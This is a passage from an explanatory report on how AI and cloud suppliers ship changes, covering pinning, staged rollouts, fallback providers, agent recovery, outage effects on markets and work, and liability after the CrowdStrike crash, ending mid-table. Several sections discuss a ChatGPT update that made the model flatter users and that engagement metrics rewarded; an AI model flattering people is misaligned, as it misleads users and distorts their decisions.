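Keeping up has advantages too. Each step is smaller, so it's easier to work out what went wrong. A company that stays on GPT-4.1 until January 2027 and then moves to GPT-6 Luna will skip the GPT-5 generation and meet all the differences at once. It will also have gone without the improvements in between, including the reduction in sycophancy that came with GPT-5.

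The British advice to "update by default" suits security patches better than models, because a patch usually closes a known hole and changes little else, while a new model can change any answer. For a system that approves refunds or writes medical notes, it makes sense to pin a version temporarily. The owner can start testing a successor when it comes out, count the negative flips as well as the average score, and switch well before the deadline. Waiting for the retirement announcement leaves little time, since at 100 graded answers a day, a test of 3,800 would take up 38 of Anthropic's 60 days' notice.

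OpenAI includes the shutdown date in the model list that programs can request, so a company's software can automatically warn its owner months ahead. To detect changes beneath a pinned model, a company can run a cheap check every hour, and run the expensive graded test once a week and whenever the hourly check raises an alarm.

An alias is the better choice for a program whose answers matter little and whose owner is unlikely to read retirement notices. The owner accepts some silent changes in return for a program that keeps running.

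## Staged rollout, canary tests and rollback

With pinning, each customer has to avoid bad updates on its own. A supplier can protect most of its customers by releasing a change to a few first and checking the results before going further. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare released software in stages before their large failures, but they sent data files and settings everywhere at once.

New software versions triggered 37% of Google's outages from 2010 to 2017, and new configurations triggered nearly as many, at 31%. Hardware triggered only 2%. These figures come from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the company's incident reports.

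The share of incidents caused by changes is less clear for AI services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft between 2020 and early 2024. It traced 24.5% to configuration and 21.5% to bugs in code, but a bug can be in a program for months before anything triggers it. Engineers ended 15.2% of the incidents by rolling back a change. Changes probably caused a larger share, since engineers can also fix a bad change without reversing it.

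### How a staged rollout works

Engineers first install the change on a small group of machines, called the canary. The other machines keep the old version and serve as a control group. After a waiting period, an automatic check compares the two groups. If the canary is about as healthy as the control, the change goes to a larger group and the process repeats. Otherwise, the release stops and the canary returns to the old version.

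Comparing the canary group with a control group makes faults easier to detect, because a small group's errors barely change the overall error rate. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by one percentage point. Engineers could mistake that rise for ordinary noise, but they would easily notice a 20% error rate in one group and almost no errors in the other. A control group is also a better comparison than last week's figures, because people use a service differently on a Sunday and a Monday.

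*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that every code and configuration change to Meta's live services has to pass such checks. Each check specifies a measurement (such as the error rate), a limit for it, and the stages where it applies, since the smallest groups produce too little data for some measurements. A check can also include a rule for missing data. A crashed computer reports nothing, so a check that skips missing data would cover only the computers that hadn't crashed.

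A staged rollout can stop a fault only if the fault appears in the small group before the waiting period ends and the check measures something that the fault changes.

### One scheme and three incidents

Suppose CrowdStrike and OpenAI had released their faulty changes to 1% of machines or users, then 10%, 50% and 100%, with an hour between steps.

| Incident | Would the fault show within an hour? | What would the check have to measure? | Share reached |
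|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's file, July 2024 | Yes, within minutes | Computers that stop reporting | 1% |
| OpenAI's monitoring tool, December 2024 | Yes, if the group included a large cluster | Failed requests, or load on the control plane | 1% or 10% |
| ChatGPT's sycophancy update, April 2025 | Only to a check that looked for it | Flattery in the answers | Probably 100% |

A staged rollout would have worked best for CrowdStrike, because its file crashed computers almost at once. But a first stage of 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers would still have included 85,000 machines, which would take about 14,000 hours to repair at ten minutes each. Starting with CrowdStrike's own computers would have been much better.

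At OpenAI, stored addresses hid the fault for 20 minutes, so the one-hour wait would have been long enough for it to appear. The actual deployment took 29 minutes and was nearly over when the first alerts came. The choice of clusters would also have mattered, because the tool overwhelmed only large ones. OpenAI had hundreds of clusters. If it had 300 and 30 were large enough to fail, a 1% step of three randomly chosen clusters would have had only a 27% chance of including a large one, while a 10% step of 30 would have had a 96% chance. The fault would therefore probably have appeared at the 10% step, though engineers could have caught it at 1% by deliberately including a large cluster.

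OpenAI's existing checks monitored its services but not the health of its clusters. They would still have detected the fault if OpenAI had waited long enough between rollout stages, because the services failed once the stored addresses expired. Engineers would have been locked out of the damaged clusters, as they were in December, but could have sent users' requests to the healthy ones.

OpenAI's sycophancy update would probably have reached everyone in three hours. It had passed a small trial that measured user approval, and a longer trial with the same measurements would probably have given the same result. OpenAI needed to grade samples of the old and new models' answers for flattery and compare the grades.

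### Faults that get through

The most detailed evidence that staged rollout works comes from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors Azure's updates as they pass through three preliminary environments and then into general use. When the system found a suspicious rollout among updates to the machines that run customers' programs, it blocked the rollout before general use 99.2% of the time. In eight months it caught 155 critical failures in these updates, and no bad update to those machines caused a severe outage. Li and colleagues were mostly Microsoft employees evaluating their own system, but a severe outage is hard to overlook.

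The Gandalf paper reports that most catastrophic faults appeared within an hour of an update, which supports a one-hour wait. But one fault took more than 32 hours to appear, so Gandalf also searches the previous 30 days.

Overlapping rollouts also make it hard to tell which change caused a fault. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters received several in one day. Gandalf counts how often a fault follows a particular update on the same machine, subtracts the cases where the fault came first, and gives the most weight to faults that appear soon after the update.

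People sometimes overrule correct warnings. When Gandalf stopped one update, the team responsible said the errors were unrelated to its work, and the release manager let the update continue. Gandalf stopped it again at the next stage. The team then looked more closely and found that its update had caused the errors. OpenAI's managers made a similar mistake when they launched the sycophantic model despite their testers' doubts.

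Engineers have some reason to distrust warnings, because many are false. KL and colleagues report that Meta cut the false-positive rate of its checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. They consider a check that often raises false alarms worse than no check at all, because its owners learn to ignore it.

No waiting period reliably catches a fault that needs a later event to trigger it. Google released its faulty quota code region by region in 2025, but nobody used the code until the release was over. *Microsoft outage* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports that a months-old bug, malfunctioning internal connections and a lack of server capacity contributed to a Microsoft outage in November 2026. The Claude Code bug that deleted the model's reasoning appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour wait would have ended before the first failure.

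Changes in a model's answers are the hardest to catch. Chen and colleagues found that people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Part of the difference may be because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But standard monitors count errors and delays, so they can miss a bad answer that involves neither.

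*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that research on canary releases mostly concerns software that engineers judge by system measurements or user engagement. It finds little formal work on using canary releases for models whose input data is also changing. Engagement is a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy, because people came back more often to the model that flattered them.

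According to SRE Weekly's summary, Lorin Hochstein argues that a slow rollout can make a problem harder to notice. If a supplier relies on complaints to find bad answers, a release to 1% of users will produce about 1% of the complaints that a full release would, and these may not stand out from the usual ones. The supplier therefore has to record which version each complaint is about.

### Rollback when the main system is down

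A rollback often depends on the system it is supposed to repair, as OpenAI's did in December 2024. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November 2025. Its staff use Cloudflare's own security products to reach their tools, and its customers had to pass a Cloudflare bot check before they could log in and change their settings. The outage disabled that check, so customers who were not already logged in could not move their websites off Cloudflare.

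*Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* recommends giving every service a "big red button", a simple action that reverses a dangerous change, and testing it before an emergency. A Google engineer once narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer that was sending out a change. During a 2017 failure that logged millions of people out, Google's teams had expected to coordinate the repair over Google's own chat and video services, but the failure affected those too.

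Some systems can recover without a rollback. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises that software keep using its previous configuration when the new one may be invalid, until a person approves the change. If Cloudflare's software had done this in November 2025, it would have rejected the oversized file and kept running on the old one, and its bot detection would have been slightly outdated.

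This is much harder with a model. Software can check whether a file is too large, but there is no equally simple check for whether a model has become too agreeable.

### Did the reforms hold?

After the December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised phased rollouts for all changes to its infrastructure configuration, emergency access to the control plane, and tests in which engineers would deliberately release bad changes. But six months later, an automatic update disconnected many of its GPU servers, and engineers again had no quick way to reach the broken machines. Configuration changes disrupted several products in June 2026 and again on 25 July.

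A good phased rollout should have limited each of these faults to a few machines, so either OpenAI did not use one or its checks missed the problem. However, recovery has sometimes been faster. The 25 July outage lasted less than an hour and a half, compared with more than four hours in December 2024.

Cloudflare failed again before it could finish any reforms. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after its worldwide outage, another configuration change reached its whole network within seconds. The change stopped traffic to 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). The company then prioritized reliability work over everything else.

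By May 2026 Cloudflare had built a system called Snapstone, which releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if its measurements get worse. It had also created backup ways for staff to reach 18 important services and practised using them with more than 200 employees. Changes to the system that runs customers' code now go to free customers first. This exposes free customers to faults first in order to protect hospitals and banks, which seems reasonable as long as the faults are short.

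Two smaller incidents became public while this work was under way. On 22 January 2026 an error in an automated routing change leaked some network routes from Miami, and a change to Cloudflare's public DNS service stopped some programs from finding websites. In August the newest entry on Cloudflare's list of post-mortems was still the announcement that the reforms were complete. The absence of later post-mortems is a good sign, but it covers only three months and only incidents that Cloudflare chose to write up.

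After its 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to test quality continuously on its live servers. Those tests would not necessarily have caught the faults of spring 2026, which were in Claude Code, not the servers. Anthropic then promised longer waiting periods, wider tests and gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable. It also said more employees would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. Many had been using a version for testing new features, which made them a poor canary group. There is little public evidence yet on how well these measures work.

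CrowdStrike now tests each content file on its own machines, then releases it to early adopters before sending it to everyone else, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told a congressional subcommittee, according to The Record. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect when a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it to safe mode without human help. If this works, it matters as much as the staged release, because it would also recover the early adopters' computers.

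Outsiders can't easily tell whether the new process works, because a bad file that CrowdStrike stops on its own machines leaves no public trace. A few years without another such crash would also prove little. If the old process would have caused one once a decade on average, it would still have had about an 80% chance of going two years without one.

### Can urgent updates wait?

The main objection to staged rollout is that delaying a security fix gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that is already public. Under the invented scheme, half of all customers would get the fix three hours late, and the average delay would be about 2.4 hours.

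Whether staging urgent updates is worthwhile depends on how fast the attack spreads and how often updates are faulty. Suppose one urgent update in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it, and that a crash does as much harm as a break-in. Releasing these updates to everyone at once would then crash an average of 0.1% of computers per update. Staging with an hour between steps prevents nearly all of these crashes, but the delay does more harm than staging prevents if attackers break into more than about 0.04% of unprotected computers an hour. Shortening the wait between steps to ten minutes raises that threshold to 0.25% an hour.

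A fast-spreading worm could exceed either rate, but most urgent updates are not responses to worms. The calculation also understates the case for staging, because it leaves out the extra harm of simultaneous crashes.

Short stages therefore answer much of the objection. A ten-minute stage would have revealed CrowdStrike's fault. Gandalf's fast check takes about five minutes. It more than halved the time Azure needed to deploy updates everywhere, because it replaced long email exchanges and manual approvals. Cloudflare now starts more than 50 staged releases in a week for a single system. Good automatic checks can make releases safer and faster, although short stages will still miss faults that take longer to appear.

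Suppliers can also let customers decide when to receive updates. CrowdStrike's customers can now set different schedules for test computers, office computers and critical machines, or hold a group on one version of the content. A hospital could accept new files immediately on a few office laptops and some hours later on the computers in its operating theatres. But most people never change a default, and KL and colleagues found that even most of Meta's engineers kept the standard health check. The supplier's default schedule will therefore protect more people than the option to set their own.

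Suppliers can also handle emergencies separately. Google requires staged rollouts only for "nonemergency" changes. But a supplier can come to treat every change as an emergency. CrowdStrike used its fast route even for its 19 July file, which was not urgent.

Even emergency fixes need some testing. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 began as engineers rushed to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The company concluded that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". If an attack is already under way, a sensible minimum would be to try the fix on a few of the supplier's own machines for several minutes and have a tested rollback ready.

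### The cost of running several versions

During a staged rollout, old and new versions have to work side by side. In March 2022 Google removed a field from a payments database after its engineers had deleted every use of it from the code. But one part of the system received new code so slowly that its live version still needed the field. Payments failed widely, and the organisers of a Pokémon GO event had to postpone it. Walcer and colleagues conclude that long gaps between rollouts make it much harder to judge whether a change is safe.

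Mixed versions also complicate the comparison between the canary and the control. A user might get one answer from the new model and have their next message routed to the old one, which continues from the new model's text. If the new model made a mistake, the old one may repeat it, making the two groups look more alike than they are. Keeping each conversation on one version avoids this but, like Anthropic's sticky routing, concentrates the harm from a faulty version on fewer users.

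The drawbacks grow when customers stay behind for months. After the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike had to add its fixes to every Windows sensor version from 7.11 onward. It recommends that customers stay within two versions of the latest one for coverage under its breach warranty, according to Mount Holyoke's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*. Each extra version also adds another combination for engineers to test and another possible cause of a customer's complaint.

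But some variety is worth maintaining. In March 2020, a change in traffic triggered an undiscovered bug in a model of network device that Google used throughout one of its networks, and a large regional outage followed. Important traffic kept moving because Google had other networks to carry it.

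## Second providers and other fallbacks

A company whose AI provider fails needs a fallback. This can be somewhere else to send its requests, as Google had when one of its networks failed, or a way to manage without them.

### What a program can do when its provider fails

The simplest response is to retry, since many faults last only seconds. But programs that fail together and retry at the same fixed interval will all retry at the same time. With exponential backoff, a program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter spreads the retries out by making each wait random. If 1,000 agents each wait a random time of up to 64 seconds between attempts, only about 30 of them try in any one second.

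*FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which 100 agents ran at once and all retried on the same schedule after the provider returned a brief error. They hit the provider's rate limit together every time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The paper recommends random, growing waits between retries, plus a circuit breaker, which stops all requests to a failing provider so that thousands of them don't pile up with no chance of success.

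Retries can't cover a long outage. The median incident took roughly 90 minutes to resolve, according to Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026*, and some took far longer. A networking failure at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, lasted 50 hours in January 2025. For outages like these, a program needs another response:

| Response | Work it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Queue the work until the provider recovers | Reports and overnight jobs | The backlog takes time to clear |
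| Switch to another provider | Urgent work that needs a strong model | The other model behaves differently, and may be down too |
| Run a smaller model on the company's own machines | Simple tasks, such as sorting messages | Weaker answers |
| Hand over to people | A few urgent or high-stakes cases | Too few people |
| Stop safely | Actions that do harm if they go wrong, such as payments | No work gets done |

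A queue can take much longer to clear than the outage lasted. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests an hour and can process 1,250. A 90-minute outage leaves 1,500 requests waiting, and the company needs six hours to clear them because it can process only 250 more an hour than it receives. After a 50-hour outage it would need more than eight days, and many of the answers would be useless by then.

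A local model shares the least with the failed provider, because it can run without an internet connection. Notebookcheck points out that small models now fit on a phone, and that Meta's free Muse Glimmer runs on a computer with 24 GB of graphics memory. Neither matches the large hosted models. A local model could probably keep sorting a shop's emails during an outage, but a company shouldn't expect it to take over a long programming task.

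Tauschek recommends choosing a response in advance for each kind of work. A bank might queue its summaries of customer calls, send fraud alerts to staff and stop its payment agent.

### An agent cut off halfway through a task

An agent that loses its model after sending a payment but before recording it can resume safely only if it has saved its progress and can repeat its actions without harm.

The record should contain the original request, the result of each step and the action the agent is about to take. The software has to save the planned action before the agent takes it, or an interruption could leave no trace of it. Tauschek advises storing the record outside the model provider's systems, so that another provider's model can continue the task.

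An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an order as paid is idempotent. Sending $100 isn't, but a payment service can make it idempotent by accepting a unique number with each request. Suppose an agent saves the line "pay invoice 512, request 8841", sends the payment and is cut off before the receipt arrives. When it resumes, it finds the line and sends request 8841 again. The service recognises the number and returns the first receipt instead of paying again. If a service doesn't accept such numbers, the agent has to check whether the payment went through, and ask a person if it can't tell.

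The replacement model also needs the conversation so far. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) put invented facts into conversations, made the first provider fail partway through, and asked the second provider's model about those facts. When their software forwarded only the user's last message, the second model almost never answered correctly. When it forwarded the whole conversation, the model answered correctly after 99.2% of 750 provider failures.

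The comparison makes ordinary failover look worse than it is. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that makes this kind of switching software, treat forwarding only the last message as the industry standard. But they also write that LiteLLM, a popular gateway to many providers, forwards the identical request. In OpenAI's usual chat format, that request contains the whole conversation. Failover mainly risks losing history in programs that leave the conversation on the provider's servers and send only the newest message.

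### How much a second provider helps

Suppose each of two providers is down for a fraction u of the time, and a fraction b of that downtime comes from causes that take down both. Each provider's separate faults then take up (1 − b)u of the time, and the two sets of separate faults coincide by chance for (1 − b)²u². The shared causes add bu. Both providers are therefore down for about

(1 − b)²u² + bu

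of the time. The fraction b does the same job here as the beta factor did for the 1,000 agents. With u = 0.5%, a customer with one provider loses about 44 hours a year, and a customer with two loses much less:

| Share of downtime with a common cause (b) | Both providers down, per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 100% | 44 hours |

A second provider is worth having even when 10% of downtime comes from causes the two providers share, since it still removes about nine-tenths of the downtime. But the remaining 4.6 hours are 20 times what a customer would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. Shared causes account for 4.4 of those hours, so a third provider exposed to the same causes would barely help.

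An estimate of b from past outages would also include cascades, in which customers leaving one provider overload the other.

Nobody outside the providers can measure b well. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 5,868 outages at 30 AI, cloud and developer services from January 2025 to October 2026. When model providers gave a cause for a disruption that affected developers, it was an upstream cloud problem 27% of the time. b is probably well below that, because a cloud problem takes down both rivals only if both depend on the part that failed. The 27% figure is also unreliable, because 95% of the status reports gave no cause and providers may be more willing to explain an outage when a supplier was at fault.

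### Testing the formula on September 2026

According to uptimes that Notebookcheck collected, ChatGPT was down for 0.36% of the 90 days to early September 2026, and Claude's chat app for 0.6%. If their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for roughly 3 of the 129,600 minutes in that period (0.0036 × 0.006 × 129,600).

On 3 September alone, ChatGPT and Claude were down at the same time for at least 34 minutes. This lowest estimate follows from Tauschek's times if ChatGPT's outage ended with OpenAI's first fix. The incident times Notebookcheck took from the status pages give 78 minutes, and eWeek counted 93. If a common cause were behind even the 34 minutes, b would be about 7% of ChatGPT's downtime and 4% of Claude's.

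One event cannot prove a common cause, though. The 3 minutes is a long-run average. In most quarters, independent outages don't overlap at all, and once in a while they overlap for half an hour or more. One 34-minute overlap every three years would produce the same average, and the chance of one in any given quarter would be about 8%. That is unusual but not very surprising, especially since four large chatbots make six pairs and people do this calculation only after a pair has failed.

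Outages can also coincide because they happen at busy times. If every outage fell within a 40-hour working week, independent outages would be expected to overlap for about 12 minutes instead of 3. OpenAI also blamed a routing error, which suggests a separate fault.

The uptime figures are also rough. OpenAI warns that they combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's experience may differ. Its status page gave Codex 100% uptime for the same 90 days, even though OpenAI had reported Codex among the products affected on 23 July, 25 July and 3 September.

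The result changes if disruption is counted differently. Wu lists about 840 hours of disruption at Anthropic and 890 at OpenAI over 22 months, or roughly 5% of the time each. The totals are apparently this high because a fault in any one developer service counts for its full length. At 5% each, chance alone would produce more than five hours of overlap in 90 days, so 34 minutes would look short.

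The overlap also depends on the product. OpenAI listed 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex as affected on 3 September. The API does not appear in these accounts, so a program that switched from Claude's API to OpenAI's would probably have kept working while people with subscriptions to both chatbots could use neither. A company can learn more about its own b by logging its failed requests to both providers than by reading any status page.

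### What goes wrong in a switch

A second provider may be unable to take over even when it is working normally. Developers adjust their prompts to one model over months, and another model may write dates in a different format, refuse requests that the first one accepted or call the company's tools with the wrong inputs. Staff also won't know where to look for its mistakes, as with an upgrade to a newer version. For some work, such as writing medical notes, waiting an hour may be safer than using a model nobody has tested on that work.

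The easiest switch is to the same model from another supplier, since the prompts still work and the errors are familiar. Claude's customers, for example, can move to Amazon's or Google's cloud. Two of the three serving faults of 2025 did not affect those clouds. But switching suppliers doesn't protect against a bad change to the model's weights, which would probably reach every supplier.

Spare capacity is another limit. Suppose a provider that handles 40% of all requests fails, and a rival that handles 30% can take on a fifth more. That extra capacity covers 6% of all requests, which is only 15% of those the failed provider handled. Providers also cap how much each customer can send, so a company with a small emergency account can't move 1,000 agents to it at once. Tauschek advises keeping the second provider's credentials, capacity and contracts active.

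Retries make the shortage worse. In the *ContinuityBench* tests, fixed-interval retries kept traffic to the fallback provider above its rate limit, which permanently locked the software out. The customer therefore lost both providers although only one had failed.

The switching software can fail too. Pandey and Singh found that theirs preserved nearly all the conversation histories with five conversations running at once, but only about 28% with 100, because it mixed them up and sent the second provider pieces of other people's conversations. In a real product, this fault could show one customer's data to another, and a test with only a few users would have missed it.

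A gateway is also one more upstream system. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in how the LiteLLM gateway counted a customer's requests in progress. When a provider failed, the gateway could leave the failed request in the count. After enough failures the count reached its limit, and the gateway rejected all new requests from that customer even though none were running. This could continue after the provider recovered.

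If a fallback fails to start one time in ten, a customer whose main provider is down 0.5% of the time loses about 4.4 hours a year, nearly the same as with a b of 10%. Testing the fallback can therefore be as valuable as finding a more independent provider, and is usually easier. eWeek suggests removing the main model from a workflow and checking that employees can finish the same task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. Tauschek would also measure answer quality, cost and the return to the first provider, which can itself fail.

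A company could also send a small share of its ordinary requests to the second provider all the time. This would reveal expired passwords and broken prompts within hours. It wouldn't test capacity, because a provider that normally gets 5% of the requests has to handle 20 times as many when it gets all of them.

### Why a silent change rarely triggers a fallback

Automatic fallbacks respond to errors and delays, and a silent change causes neither. Even a company with a perfectly tested second provider would have kept using the flattering version of GPT-4o for as long as OpenAI served it.

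Some faults show up only later, as misleading errors. In another LiteLLM bug that Pandey and Singh describe, a model asked for two tools at once, and the gateway gave both requests the same number. The program receiving them joined the two sets of instructions into one garbled line and saved it in the conversation. Nothing failed until the next turn, which produced what looked like a network error. Switching providers at that point would have sent the garbled line to the new model.

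A fallback that reacted to bad answers would need a way to grade them. Detecting a rise in errors from 2% to 3% can take thousands of graded answers, as calculated earlier, so the switch might come weeks late. A more sensitive trigger would react sooner but also switch when nothing was wrong, and each false alarm would expose customers to a less familiar model.

Comparing the two providers' models takes less work, because nobody has to know the right answers. A company can send both the same small sample of requests and track how often they disagree. If they normally disagree on 8% of requests and the rate rises to 15%, one of the models has probably changed, or the requests have. Rerunning old prompts would show which. A person should then decide whether to switch, since the change might be an improvement.

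### What people do when the AI is down

Outages also show how much people rely on AI. Their timing has little to do with users' plans, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments and compare them with the same hours on other days.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US stocks fell during ChatGPT outages. The study examined eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading fell only after about 30 minutes, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news. Chong puts the overall drop at roughly 10% of average volume and Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, at roughly 6%, although both articles come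 from the researchers' own university.

Eight outages is a small sample, but a later study of 21 found a similar effect. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compares private investors' trading during each five minutes of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, using data from 2023 and 2024. During outages, volume fell by 5.6%, signs of disagreement among investors increased, and the part of price volatility common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. The study concludes that ChatGPT leads people to trade alike. If so, an unannounced change to the model could also move many of them in the same direction. The data don't show who was using ChatGPT, however, and some investors may have switched to another chatbot, which would make the true effect larger than measured.

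Cheng told Lee that fear of a market shutdown from one tool's outage is "unwarranted" because large institutions use several tools. That is reasonable for an analyst, who can open a rival chatbot in seconds, but less reassuring for software that can't switch so easily, or if the rivals fail at the same time.

The split between building and running is clearer in programming. Wu studied people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of each new program and its trades. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of operators releasing a new trading program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 66% two days later and 123% three days later. The rebound may reflect delayed work, but it could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than usual.

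Trading programs that were already running made as many of the main kinds of trade as usual. They follow fixed rules, act in milliseconds and don't call an AI model. If fixed rules are good enough for a routine task, a company can get the same protection by having a model write a program for it instead of calling the model each time.

Wu's evidence has gaps. The blockchain doesn't show who uses AI, and on a second, cheaper blockchain the decline was smaller and appeared only in some measures. One kind of trade, in which programs sell the collateral of risky loans, fell sharply during outages. Wu could not explain the drop but found that its timing didn't fit programs losing access to AI. Such trades come in bursts when prices move, so the outages may have coincided with quiet periods.

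Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 caused a longer interruption. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around half for two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose. Some output may therefore have been lost because people spent time finding a way back to ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* (2025) also found that open-source developers were less productive during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies.

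ChatGPT was only a few months old then. People have since built much more of their work around AI, but they also have more competing services to switch to, so the size of the Italian effects is a poor guide to how much an outage would matter today.

Whether people can take over from a failed model depends on what they remember how to do. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users who were asked to go without language models for four days. Their work suffered, though some rediscovered parts of their profession that they valued.

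Workers may also be unwilling to go back to working without AI. METR (2026), a research group that measures how much AI speeds up programmers, reported that significantly more developers were declining to join its study because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which put some people off. Developers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to, and a company whose fallback is its own staff could check by switching the AI off for an afternoon.

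## Liability, contracts and regulation

A company pays to keep a second provider in reserve and usually bears most of the loss if that reserve fails. The supplier decides how carefully to release each change but pays for only part of the damage, so it has less reason to be careful than its customers would like.

CrowdStrike's accounts suggest that the company bore only a small part of the losses from the July 2024 crash. From then to the end of April 2026, it recorded about $196 million in related expenses after insurance, according to its *Commitments and Contingencies* and a later quarterly report. That is about 4% of $5 billion, the low end of the estimated losses for the Fortune 500. The true share is probably higher, because the $196 million doesn't count lost sales and may leave out the "customer commitment packages" the company offered.

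Suppose a supplier could spend $5 million a year on better testing and cut the yearly chance of a $5 billion crash from 2% to 0.1%. The testing would prevent an average of $95 million in losses a year. A supplier that bears 4% of the losses would save only $3.8 million, so it would lose money on testing that prevents losses worth 19 times its cost.

Loading the new file on one working computer would have cost CrowdStrike almost nothing, and its own interest was reason enough to do it, so money alone doesn't explain what happened.

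### What contracts pay for

CrowdStrike typically promises that its cloud services will perform in line with "general industry standards that are reasonably applicable" and largely as its online help pages describe. A customer who relies on this promise may first have to show what the industry standard was. If most security companies sent data files to all their customers at once in 2024, CrowdStrike could argue that it had met the standard.

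A similar promise from an AI company would probably give customers little protection against an unannounced change. Help pages explain how to send a request and what a model can do, but they rarely specify how frank its answers will be. A customer who got the flattering version of GPT-4o would have had trouble finding a sentence in those pages that the model's behavior contradicted.

A customer who proves a breach may still recover little, because contracts often cap the supplier's liability. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike over losses it puts at about $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects a court either to find Delta's case weak or to cap the damages at a few million dollars under Georgia law, according to 2LT International News. A $5 million payment would cover 1% of Delta's claimed losses.

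A contract may offer service credits (discounts on later bills) for outages. Suppose a shop pays $20,000 a month for a model, and its contract gives a 10% credit for any month with less than 99.9% uptime. A six-hour outage lowers uptime to about 99.2%, so the shop gets $2,000 back, even if it lost $200,000 in sales. Because the credit depends on the size of the bill, a customer who uses a cheap model for an important job gets almost nothing back when it fails.

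Availability is easier to promise than behaviour because provider and customer can both measure downtime. OpenAI promises not to update dated snapshots, and Google says, more weakly, that its stable models "usually don't change". Both statements are about which model a customer gets, so a serving bug could make the answers worse without violating either.

A provider could promise stable behaviour by agreeing on a set of test prompts with a customer and compensating the customer if the score fell by more than two points. But each customer would want different prompts, and confirming a small change in score takes thousands of graded answers. Advance notice of changes to settings and system prompts would be easier to arrange, though it wouldn't cover bugs the provider hasn't noticed.

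### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia on 25 October 2024. The airline had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses, according to ASIS International. Delta later put the cost at $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50 million saved on fuel.

Delta's complaint against CrowdStrike includes claims of breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass and fraud. Delta says that CrowdStrike skipped routine testing and staged deployment, and installed the file on Delta's computers without its knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike replies that the subscription agreement allowed it to access and update Delta's systems, and that claims that go beyond the contract are improper under Georgia law.

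On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could pursue much of its case against CrowdStrike, including the claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). ch-aviation reports that the judge also found Delta's allegations of unauthorised access detailed enough to go ahead, including the allegation that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny. A ruling at this stage decides whether the allegations would support a claim if true, and Delta still has to prove them.

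Courts are often less willing to let a contract limit damages for gross negligence than for ordinary carelessness. To show gross negligence, Delta can point out that CrowdStrike released its sensor software in stages but not its data files. CrowdStrike did make some checks, and although they were poor evidence about the new file, they make it harder to argue that the company took no care at all.

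CrowdStrike also disputes how much of the loss it caused. It and Microsoft both say Delta recovered slowly because its IT systems were outdated and it refused offers of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta was by far the hardest hit US airline. That fits this defence but doesn't prove it, since Delta may also have had more affected computers in critical places. If Delta could reasonably have recovered in two days, and its losses were spread evenly over the five days, CrowdStrike could argue that 60% of the losses were Delta's own fault. Delta could answer that it needed so much help only because the faulty file had to be removed by hand.

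No court has decided who is right. When CrowdStrike filed its report for the quarter to April 2026, the case was still in discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. The US government has closed its own investigation of Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

The other suits against CrowdStrike have mostly failed:

| Who sued | Complaint | Outcome |
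|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's shareholders | The company made false or misleading statements | A judge dismissed the suit in January 2026, and nobody appealed in time |
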